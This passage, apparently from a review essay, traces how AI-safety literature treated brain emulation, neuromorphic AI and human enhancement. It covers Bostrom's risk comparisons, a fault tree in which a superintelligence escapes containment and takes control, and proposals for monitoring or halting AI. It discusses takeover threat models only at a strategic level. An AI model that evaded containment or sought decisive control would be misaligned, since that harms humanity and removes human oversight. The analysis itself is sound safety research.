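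Even if emulation were safer, work towards it might lead first to neuromorphic AI, which imitates some of the brain's organisation without reproducing any person. Bostrom thought this would probably be less safe than AI designed from general principles, because engineers can imitate a part without understanding it. Neuromorphic AI would not have human motives by default, and it might also lack the transparency of a carefully designed machine. In his example, someone who ranks emulation best, designed AI second and neuromorphic AI last pushes for emulation and gets neuromorphic AI instead.

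### Two transitions instead of one

Successful emulation would not remove the danger from AI. Bostrom thought mature AI would be more powerful than emulation, so people who had emulation might well build AI too. They would then face two dangerous transitions. If AI came first, there might be only one, because emulation would then be needed only to preserve particular people.

He gave no figures, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose that AI alone carries a 30 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. Emulation carries only a 10 per cent risk, and AI that arrives afterwards, in a world with uploads, carries 25 per cent. The total risk of having emulation first is

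0.10 + (0.90 × 0.25) = 0.325

or 32.5 per cent. The second risk applies only in the 90 per cent of cases in which people have survived the first, which is why the total is slightly less than 35 per cent. Having uploads makes AI safer in this example, but the whole route is still more dangerous than AI alone. To break even, the later risk from AI would have to fall to about 22 per cent, because (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 is 0.222.

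Bostrom thought uploads might reduce that later risk in some ways. They would be faster and more numerous than biological humans, so an early AI would have a smaller lead over them. He gave this argument little weight because the lead might still be large. Uploads copied from exceptionally able people would reduce it further.

Uploads might also have much more time to prepare. If the leading project was six months ahead and ran its uploads at 100,000 times human speed, they would have 50,000 subjective years to work on controlling AI before any other uploads existed. If they used their lead to become the only power in the world, they could take as long as they liked. This assumes that they are cooperative, patient and interested in safety, and that they can solve the problem by thinking. Like the survey's team of fast researchers, they would have to wait a very long time for the results of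 experiments in the outside world.

If they do so well that the later risk from AI falls to 15 per cent, the total for the emulation route is 23.5 per cent, clearly better than 30. But if half of all attempts to promote emulation lead instead to neuromorphic AI, with a risk of 40 per cent, the average risk of promoting emulation rises to about 32 per cent and the decision changes again. Someone can therefore believe emulation is the safer technology and still have good reason not to promote it, though these numbers are as arbitrary as the earlier ones.

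Bostrom concluded that it was "very unclear" how the total risks compared. He thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI and not too worried about neuromorphic AI, competing powers or a second transition. That person would also have to expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. Similar arrival times are harder to expect now because AI has advanced much faster than emulation.

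All these comparisons give future people the same weight as those alive today. Someone who cared mainly about people already alive would have more reason to hurry, because almost all of them will otherwise die within a century, and a friendly superintelligence might be able to extend their lives or upload them. Bostrom thought faster progress on emulation looked desirable from that standpoint, even if it increased the risk of catastrophe.

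### What the 2011 workshop recommended

People around MIRI had discussed the same question for several years. Salamon described an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to enter the age of AGI. She suggested it might help because psychology could guide the choice of people to emulate and the design of institutions that gave them good incentives, and because large numbers of fast uploads could monitor the less human AGIs that came later. She also said in a talk on her joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, that emulation was not a stable resting point, which is the same difficulty as Bostrom's second transition.

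A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference run by MIRI's predecessor, produced a more cautious recommendation. Salamon and Muehlhauser published a report on it in 2012. According to the report, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, the participants gave "a roughly 14% chance of win" if AI built from scratch came first, whether or not its makers had designed it to be friendly. Yet their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate work related to emulation. The deciding reason was that such work would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare.

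The 2009 and 2011 results are compatible. A person can think that a world with emulation is safer and still oppose speeding up the research, either because it might lead to neuromorphic AI or because everything would happen too soon. Both groups were small and drawn from people already concerned about AGI. The 2012 report acknowledged "many shortcomings" in how it had collected opinions.

The 14 per cent estimate makes the recommendation more surprising, because such pessimism about AI should favour emulation. Suppose again that emulation carries a 10 per cent risk. It would be worth it if uploads raised the chance of surviving AI from 14 per cent to only about 15.6 per cent, since 0.90 × 0.156 is 0.14. The participants must therefore have given considerable weight to the effects of the research itself, or have doubted that uploads would help much.

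Readers of the report disagreed about both points. One did not see why neuromorphic AI should come before emulation, since people who could simulate individual neurons would still have to work out how to combine them into a mind. Another replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for intelligence and that existing brains were an example of how to arrange them. Researchers could probably also simulate some simpler parts of the brain before the whole.

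In a longer exchange about how people would use emulation, one reader argued that uploads would give more time both to those building dangerous AGIs and to those trying to make AGI safe, so the balance would improve only if the careful side controlled most of the uploads. Another thought that whoever controlled the uploads would have no strong reason to build an AGI immediately and could stop to think. The first reader replied that they might build one anyway out of stupidity. Bostrom's 50,000 years of preparation depend on the second reader being right, because the leading project could instead spend its six months building an AI.

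One reader also pointed out that if humanity should not accelerate emulation because it would bring superintelligence sooner, it should not accelerate AI built from scratch either. One of the report's authors agreed.

### The stronger case for cleverer people

Bostrom was more favourable to cognitive enhancement. He started from the survey's worry that cleverer people would build AI sooner, and asked whether they would be better prepared for it.

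Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow with the time spent in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. Asteroids are a state risk, because the longer we go without protection, the more likely one is to hit us. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across it twice as fast does not halve the danger. If takeoff is fast, the transition to superintelligence is also a step risk, so an earlier date matters mainly because people may have done less to prepare.

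If enhancement sped up all research equally, people would have done the same amount of safety work by the time AI arrived. Bostrom gave two reasons to expect safety work to gain more. First, he thought controlling a superintelligence depended unusually heavily on exceptional insight, while developing AI and emulation depended more on trial and error, which extra intelligence can replace less easily. Second, seeing why the problem matters takes foresight, so a cleverer society might put more of its effort into solving it. Cleverer people would also be better at applying whatever solutions existed when AI arrived and at improvising what was missing.

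In the earlier example, AGI is thirty years away and a method for making it safe is forty years away. If enhancement makes AI research one and a half times as fast and safety research two and a half times as fast, AGI arrives in twenty years and the safety method in sixteen. The safety method comes first only if the speed-up factor for safety research is more than one and a third times that for AI research. Bostrom gave reasons to expect enhancement to speed up safety research more than AI research, but did not estimate how much more.

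His first reason has weakened. Much safety research since 2014 has consisted of experiments on trained neural networks, and even clever researchers cannot run these experiments until the networks exist. This does not affect his other reason, but intelligent people can disagree about whether a problem is urgent.

Enhancement could also be harmful if avoiding the main danger depended more on experience than on insight. Bostrom imagined a future weapon that would give every later war a one in ten chance of destroying humanity. People might need several generations to learn to avoid war, as the countries of the European Union did after centuries of fighting. Enhancement would make things worse if it led to the weapon sooner without helping people learn this. Persson and Savulescu's objection to cognitive enhancement is strongest in cases like this.

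Modest enhancement has an important advantage over emulation because it need not create a new kind of powerful mind. It adds little or nothing to the risk of the first transition and may reduce the risk of the second. This is less true of the most extreme genetic methods, which might produce a superintelligence.

Bostrom added that most of his argument applied equally to non-biological ways of improving how people think, individually or collectively. These could take less time than genetic selection. For example, a better method for finding and weighing evidence could help adults already working on the problem.

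## How have later reviews classified enhancement?

Sotala and Yampolskiy still classified enhancement as a societal proposal when they revised their survey as a book chapter in 2017. They also still listed merging with machines among the measures they thought most worth studying, but now called it short-term instead of medium-term. The rest of the list was nearly the same, so this may be more a change of wording than of opinion.

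Other writers split the category, treating the same technologies as ways to contain a superintelligence, design one, or make people part of one. Some used enhanced people as an example of what could go wrong.

### Keeping up as a form of containment

Barrett and Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, stayed closest to the survey. Their paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, lists five ways to reduce the risk, drawn heavily from Sotala and Yampolskiy: review boards for research projects, support for safety research, human enhancement, confinement of AIs, and AIs that restrain other AIs. Enhancement here means anything that helps people keep up with AI, so that no AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. Their examples are brain–computer interfaces and uploading.

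They arranged the possible failures in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of events could cause an accident, for instance at a nuclear power plant. In their tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People create a "seed AI" that can start this process.
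3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum place enhancement under their third condition, together with confinement and AIs that restrain other AIs. The survey had classed the other two as external constraints. By adding enhancement, Barrett and Baum in effect adopted the broad reading that Chalmers's definition of "external constraints" had allowed. Their scheme is not entirely consistent, because a footnote excludes containment measures that are taken by the rest of society and not built into the AI, but their list includes enhancement, which is plainly such a measure.

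The catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Enhancement that stopped every AI from gaining a decisive advantage would therefore be enough by itself. The disagreement with Sotala and Yampolskiy is partly a difference in scope. The tree covers only catastrophes in which a superintelligence has taken control, while Sotala and Yampolskiy also worried about AGIs that could do great harm without taking control. Barrett and Baum also doubted that enhancement would work, because the technology might arrive after the seed AI and enhanced people might build an unsafe superintelligence themselves. They also mention moral objections to modifying human nature.

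They give no probabilities, but an example with invented ones shows how much the side effects could matter. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone creates a seed AI and a 90 per cent chance that containment then fails. The chance of both is 45 per cent, before counting the other four conditions. Now suppose enhancement cuts the chance that containment fails to 80 per cent, but cleverer researchers raise the chance of a seed AI to 60 per cent. The chance of both rises to 48 per cent, which is slightly worse than without enhancement. To keep it at 45 per cent, enhancement would have to cut the chance that containment fails to 75 per cent.

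The model also leaves out one reason people wanted enhancement. Chalmers had wanted people to be the machines' peers for its own sake, but Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. On that assumption, keeping up with the machines matters only if it prevents some further disaster.

Yampolskiy later doubted that people could keep up with AI by ordinary means. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected the arguments of people who doubt that AI is dangerous, many of whom the survey had covered under "do nothing", and sorted them by the mistakes they saw in each. One mistake is confidence that people will adapt to AI as they have adapted to earlier changes. They reply that AI will become increasingly hard to keep up with. Their reply addresses people who expect to adjust without much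 effort, so it doesn't reject implants or uploading. But the faster AI improves, the more any enhancement would have to achieve.

### Humans inside the AI

According to the survey, a response must deal with nearly all AGIs. Turchin and Denkenberger based their whole scheme on a similar requirement in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. They call a solution local if it affects only one AI and global if it affects any AI that someone might build. A laboratory that gave its own AI perfect values would have only a local solution. They classified most of the survey's proposals as local.

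"Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem" sorts global solutions by whether there would be no superintelligent AI, one or many, then adds a fourth class, "humans inside AI", that isn't based on number. Enhancement had fit poorly among the societal proposals, and it fits poorly here too, because the same technologies also appear in the other classes. An AI built around one person is still one AI, and a billion uploads are many.

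| Class | Place for enhanced people and uploads |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| One AI | A single fast upload stops anyone else from building AI, or people with implants act as the "neurons" of one large system |
| Many AIs | Uploads arrive before other AIs, or augmented people add to the number and variety of powerful minds |
| Humans inside AI | A superintelligence grows out of one person's mind, a network of linked people, genetically modified people or a large group of uploads |

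Genetic modification is the oddest entry in the last class, because it can happen without any AI for the modified people to be inside. The class also includes companies and nation states that gradually become superintelligent while keeping their human members. In all these cases, people remain part of the most powerful minds.

Turchin and Denkenberger think this could remove the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would accept. If an AI grows around a person, they argue, there is only one agent, with evolving values, rather than two whose values have to match. Turney had made much the same claim about his link between a brain and an AGI. This may be true for the person at the center, but everyone else would still face a superintelligence with somebody else's values, which might evolve into something they dislike.

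Turchin and Denkenberger worry instead about a second transition like Bostrom's, in which the merged system becomes an AI that no longer needs the people inside it. They conclude that any such system would have to include an "AI police" to prevent this. Merger, like uploading in the survey, would therefore need another safeguard.

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, is their main example of someone who promotes merger as a safety measure. They describe him as the most prominent supporter of safety through many AIs. In his plan, research teams would share their work so that none got far ahead, and people would upgrade themselves so that AI did not make them obsolete. They also list Neuralink in their table of single-AI solutions, where its users are the neurons of one system, and under "humans inside AI", where a network of people connected by implants becomes superintelligent.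 People who became neurons of a larger mind might have little control over what it does, whereas users in Musk's plan would remain separate people able to compete with AI.

The plan is meant to prevent one AI or company from gaining control of everything, but it does less to stop an AI that can do great damage without controlling anything. Turchin and Denkenberger give the examples of a dangerous virus and a very large cobalt-laced nuclear bomb, and think that many AIs watching one another could probably prevent such attacks. Implants would help only if their users could watch the AIs too, which is doubtful if Shulman is right that the machine half of a hybrid would soon do almost all of the thinking. Openness could also speed up dangerous research, as Bostrom had pointed out.

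An implant has a much smaller role in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which lists "a direct neurological link with the user" as one way people might give an AI instructions, along with computer code, recorded data about human history and an ordinary keyboard. Here Turney's link is only an input device, and it would not have to make anyone more intelligent. Critch and Krueger distinguish instruction from control, meaning the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when instructions fail, for instance by unplugging the machine. A neural link might improve instruction considerably without giving people a way to switch the AI off.

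### Emulation becomes a kind of AGI design

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) discusses brain emulation but leaves out human enhancement. It was written to update the literature after Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, and covers the nature of AGI, forecasts, safety problems, design ideas and public policy. The policy chapter discusses regulation, research funding and professional norms, but not making people more capable.

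Everitt and colleagues first mention emulation when discussing forecasts, noting that Kurzweil estimated when AGI would arrive by extrapolating technology trends to the point at which people could emulate a brain. They mention it again in reply to Toby Walsh, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Walsh argued that faster computers need not become cleverer than people, just as a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Everitt and colleagues answer that the possibility of brain emulation weakens this argument, presumably because an emulation would start with a human mind instead of a dog's.

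The longest discussion comes under "human-inspired designs", which they treat as a way to give an AGI the right values. They report Daniel Eth's claim that emulation is probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if researchers copy the brains of particularly moral people. David Jilk and his co-authors made a similar case for neuromorphic AGI, arguing that people already know a great deal about human drives and so could anticipate the dangers of such a machine and plan its training accordingly.

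Everitt and colleagues call both ideas controversial and cite Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's doubts about their safety. Jilk and his co-authors reply that it will probably be hard to prove anything about any kind of AGI. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether other approaches will ever produce mathematical guarantees stronger than the trust people might place in an emulation.

Everitt and colleagues thus compare emulation with other designs for a safe AGI, which the survey had mostly not done. The change of category also shifts attention away from the person whose brain is copied, because the discussion does not depend on whether that person benefits.

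Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed taking even less from the brain. Much of what humans value depends on neural circuits that all mammals share, so a learning system could start with these common values and infer the rest from human behaviour. For instance, it might assume that parents want to protect their young, then learn from observation how much risk they let their children take. According to Everitt and colleagues, this approach, which involves neither copying a brain nor making anyone more intelligent, would avoid the problems of both emulation and neuromorphic AGI.

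Turchin and Denkenberger also treat uploads as a kind of AI design, but their reasoning is commercial. They suggest that if someone sold a cheap, safe "robotic brain" that did almost everything customers wanted and did not improve itself, there would be little economic reason to build other AIs. The product might be an upload or a simplified model of a human brain. If an upload is a person, however, using uploads to prevent a catastrophe in this way would mean selling millions of copies of someone, which is close to what Hanson feared pirates would do.

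### Enhanced people as a source of danger

Critch and Krueger use sudden enhancement to illustrate a danger, asking readers to imagine that in ten years half of all humans will be able to think a thousand times as fast as they do now. This might be wonderful for science and diplomacy. But if the parts of the economy that sped up most were the polluting ones, people could ruin the environment very quickly. Rapid social change might also encourage many groups to try to seize power by destructive means.

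Critch and Krueger use the example to illustrate a concern about AI. They worry that researchers will learn to make one AI do what one person wants and assume the main problem is solved. Others would soon copy the method, and a world with many powerful, obedient AIs might be unstable in the same way as a world with many very fast people.

Their thought experiment also counts against Koene's balance of intelligence, since the fast half of humanity are one another's equals and could ruin the environment without any bad motives. It is a weaker objection to slow or modest enhancement, because it depends largely on the change being so big and on half of humanity getting none of it. People would also have more time to adapt their institutions if the same change took a century.

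Enhancement also complicates Critch and Krueger's key definitions. They call an AI "prepotent" if it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans then in existence could stop it. If ordinary people could not stop an AI but a team of fast uploads could, whether the AI is prepotent depends on whether the uploads are human. If only uploads remain, whether humanity has survived depends on the same question. Critch and Krueger deliberately set that question aside because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most present-day approaches to safety. That is reasonable for a guide to technical AI research, but the answer could determine whether a plan to save humanity by uploading it succeeds or ends in extinction.

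Turchin and Denkenberger are less neutral. They rank the possible outcomes of AI on five levels. The lowest, which they consider unacceptable, is the survival of at least one human, "for example, as an upload". The highest is a benevolent AI that does more good than people can now imagine. Uploading also appears in their paper as part of several proposed solutions.

Critch and Krueger do count enhanced cognitive abilities as a possible benefit of AI in their introduction, and one of their twenty-nine research directions is "AI-assisted deliberation". Here, fairly capable AI comes first and then helps people think, which reverses the order in most of the survey's proposals. This approach is closer to Bostrom's suggestion that people could improve their reasoning by non-biological means, and it requires neither surgery nor a new generation of children.

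### Enhancement during a halt

The plan on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book is to work on human enhancement during a shutdown of AI development, in the hope that enhanced people could then solve the alignment problem. The survey had treated enhancement and relinquishing a technology as separate proposals. In this plan they depend on each other, because the shutdown allows time for enhancement, which could then make it safe to end the shutdown.

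In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, the halt in this plan acts on the second condition by preventing anyone from creating a seed AI. Enhancing people's intelligence acts on the fourth, since smarter people are supposed to succeed in giving an AI safe goals where others would fail. Neither part of the plan involves containment or requires people to keep up with a superintelligence. As long as the halt lasts, the plan answers the two main doubts about enhancement, that AGI might arrive first and that it would outpace enhanced people.

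Most of the difficulty then lies in the halt. Turchin and Denkenberger had already listed several problems with banning AI, though not in response to this plan. They thought a global ban would work only with something like a world government. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would need much tighter and faster controls, and perhaps the power to attack laboratories. They expected little support for such an agency unless a spectacular accident happened first. Governments could also close the world's chip factories, which numbered about 200 at the time, but Turchin and Denkenberger thought enough computers probably already existed for someone to create AI.

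They concluded that a "no AI" solution would be "immoral and ineffective". This is harsher than their ranking of outcomes, which treats a well-enforced ban as acceptable. The word "immoral" may refer mainly to the more violent measures in the same class, which include nuclear strikes on research centres and deliberate economic collapse. An agreed halt with a definite purpose is a different kind of proposal, to which their practical objections apply more strongly than their moral ones.

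If the halt had to last the decades that Shulman expected genetic methods to take, several generations of political leaders would have to maintain it. If it ended early, the world might have many more people capable of building a superintelligence and still no method for making one safe. Barrett and Baum's warning that enhanced people might create an unsafe AI would then be especially relevant. The website's reassurance that enhanced people would still have human emotions is about their motives, and people with good motives can still make a fatal mistake.

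The plan also conflicts with Musk's version of merger, which requires research teams to go on building capable AIs for people to keep up with. Yudkowsky and Soares want that work to stop, so the enhancement they recommend has to come mainly from changes to people. The survey would still have put both plans in the same family.

### Why did the category break up?

The best-documented change is in what safety researchers worked on. Everitt and colleagues describe several research agendas, published after the survey, that were meant to turn "lofty" questions about AGI into concrete machine learning problems. The problems include how to specify an AI's goals, how to make it accept correction, and how to prevent disastrous mistakes while it learns. Of the agendas they compared, only the Future of Life Institute's covered the legal, economic and political consequences of AGI.

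We can only infer that this change pushed enhancement out, because Everitt and colleagues give no reason for omitting it. But someone looking for problems to solve with machine learning has little use for a memory drug or embryo selection, while an emulated brain is a possible design for an AI. That would explain why their review kept emulation but dropped the related proposals. Critch and Krueger's omission has a simpler explanation, since they chose their research directions from within AI research.

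Barrett and Baum thought enhancement might come too late, and Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that people lacked the technology for uploading while large companies were making rapid progress with neural networks. Neither pair dropped enhancement as a category because of these doubts.

Shorter forecasts could make slow methods look less useful, but they do not explain the 2018 review's treatment of enhancement. Everitt and colleagues report that the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave median dates for human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. A later survey by Katja Grace and her co-authors, with 352 replies from machine-learning researchers, gave a median of 2061. The later survey asked a slightly different question, about when AI would do every task better than human workers, but it still gave no reason to think that time for enhancement was running out. Shorter forecasts could have reduced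 reviewers' interest in enhancement only more recently, and they could equally have made a halt seem more urgent.
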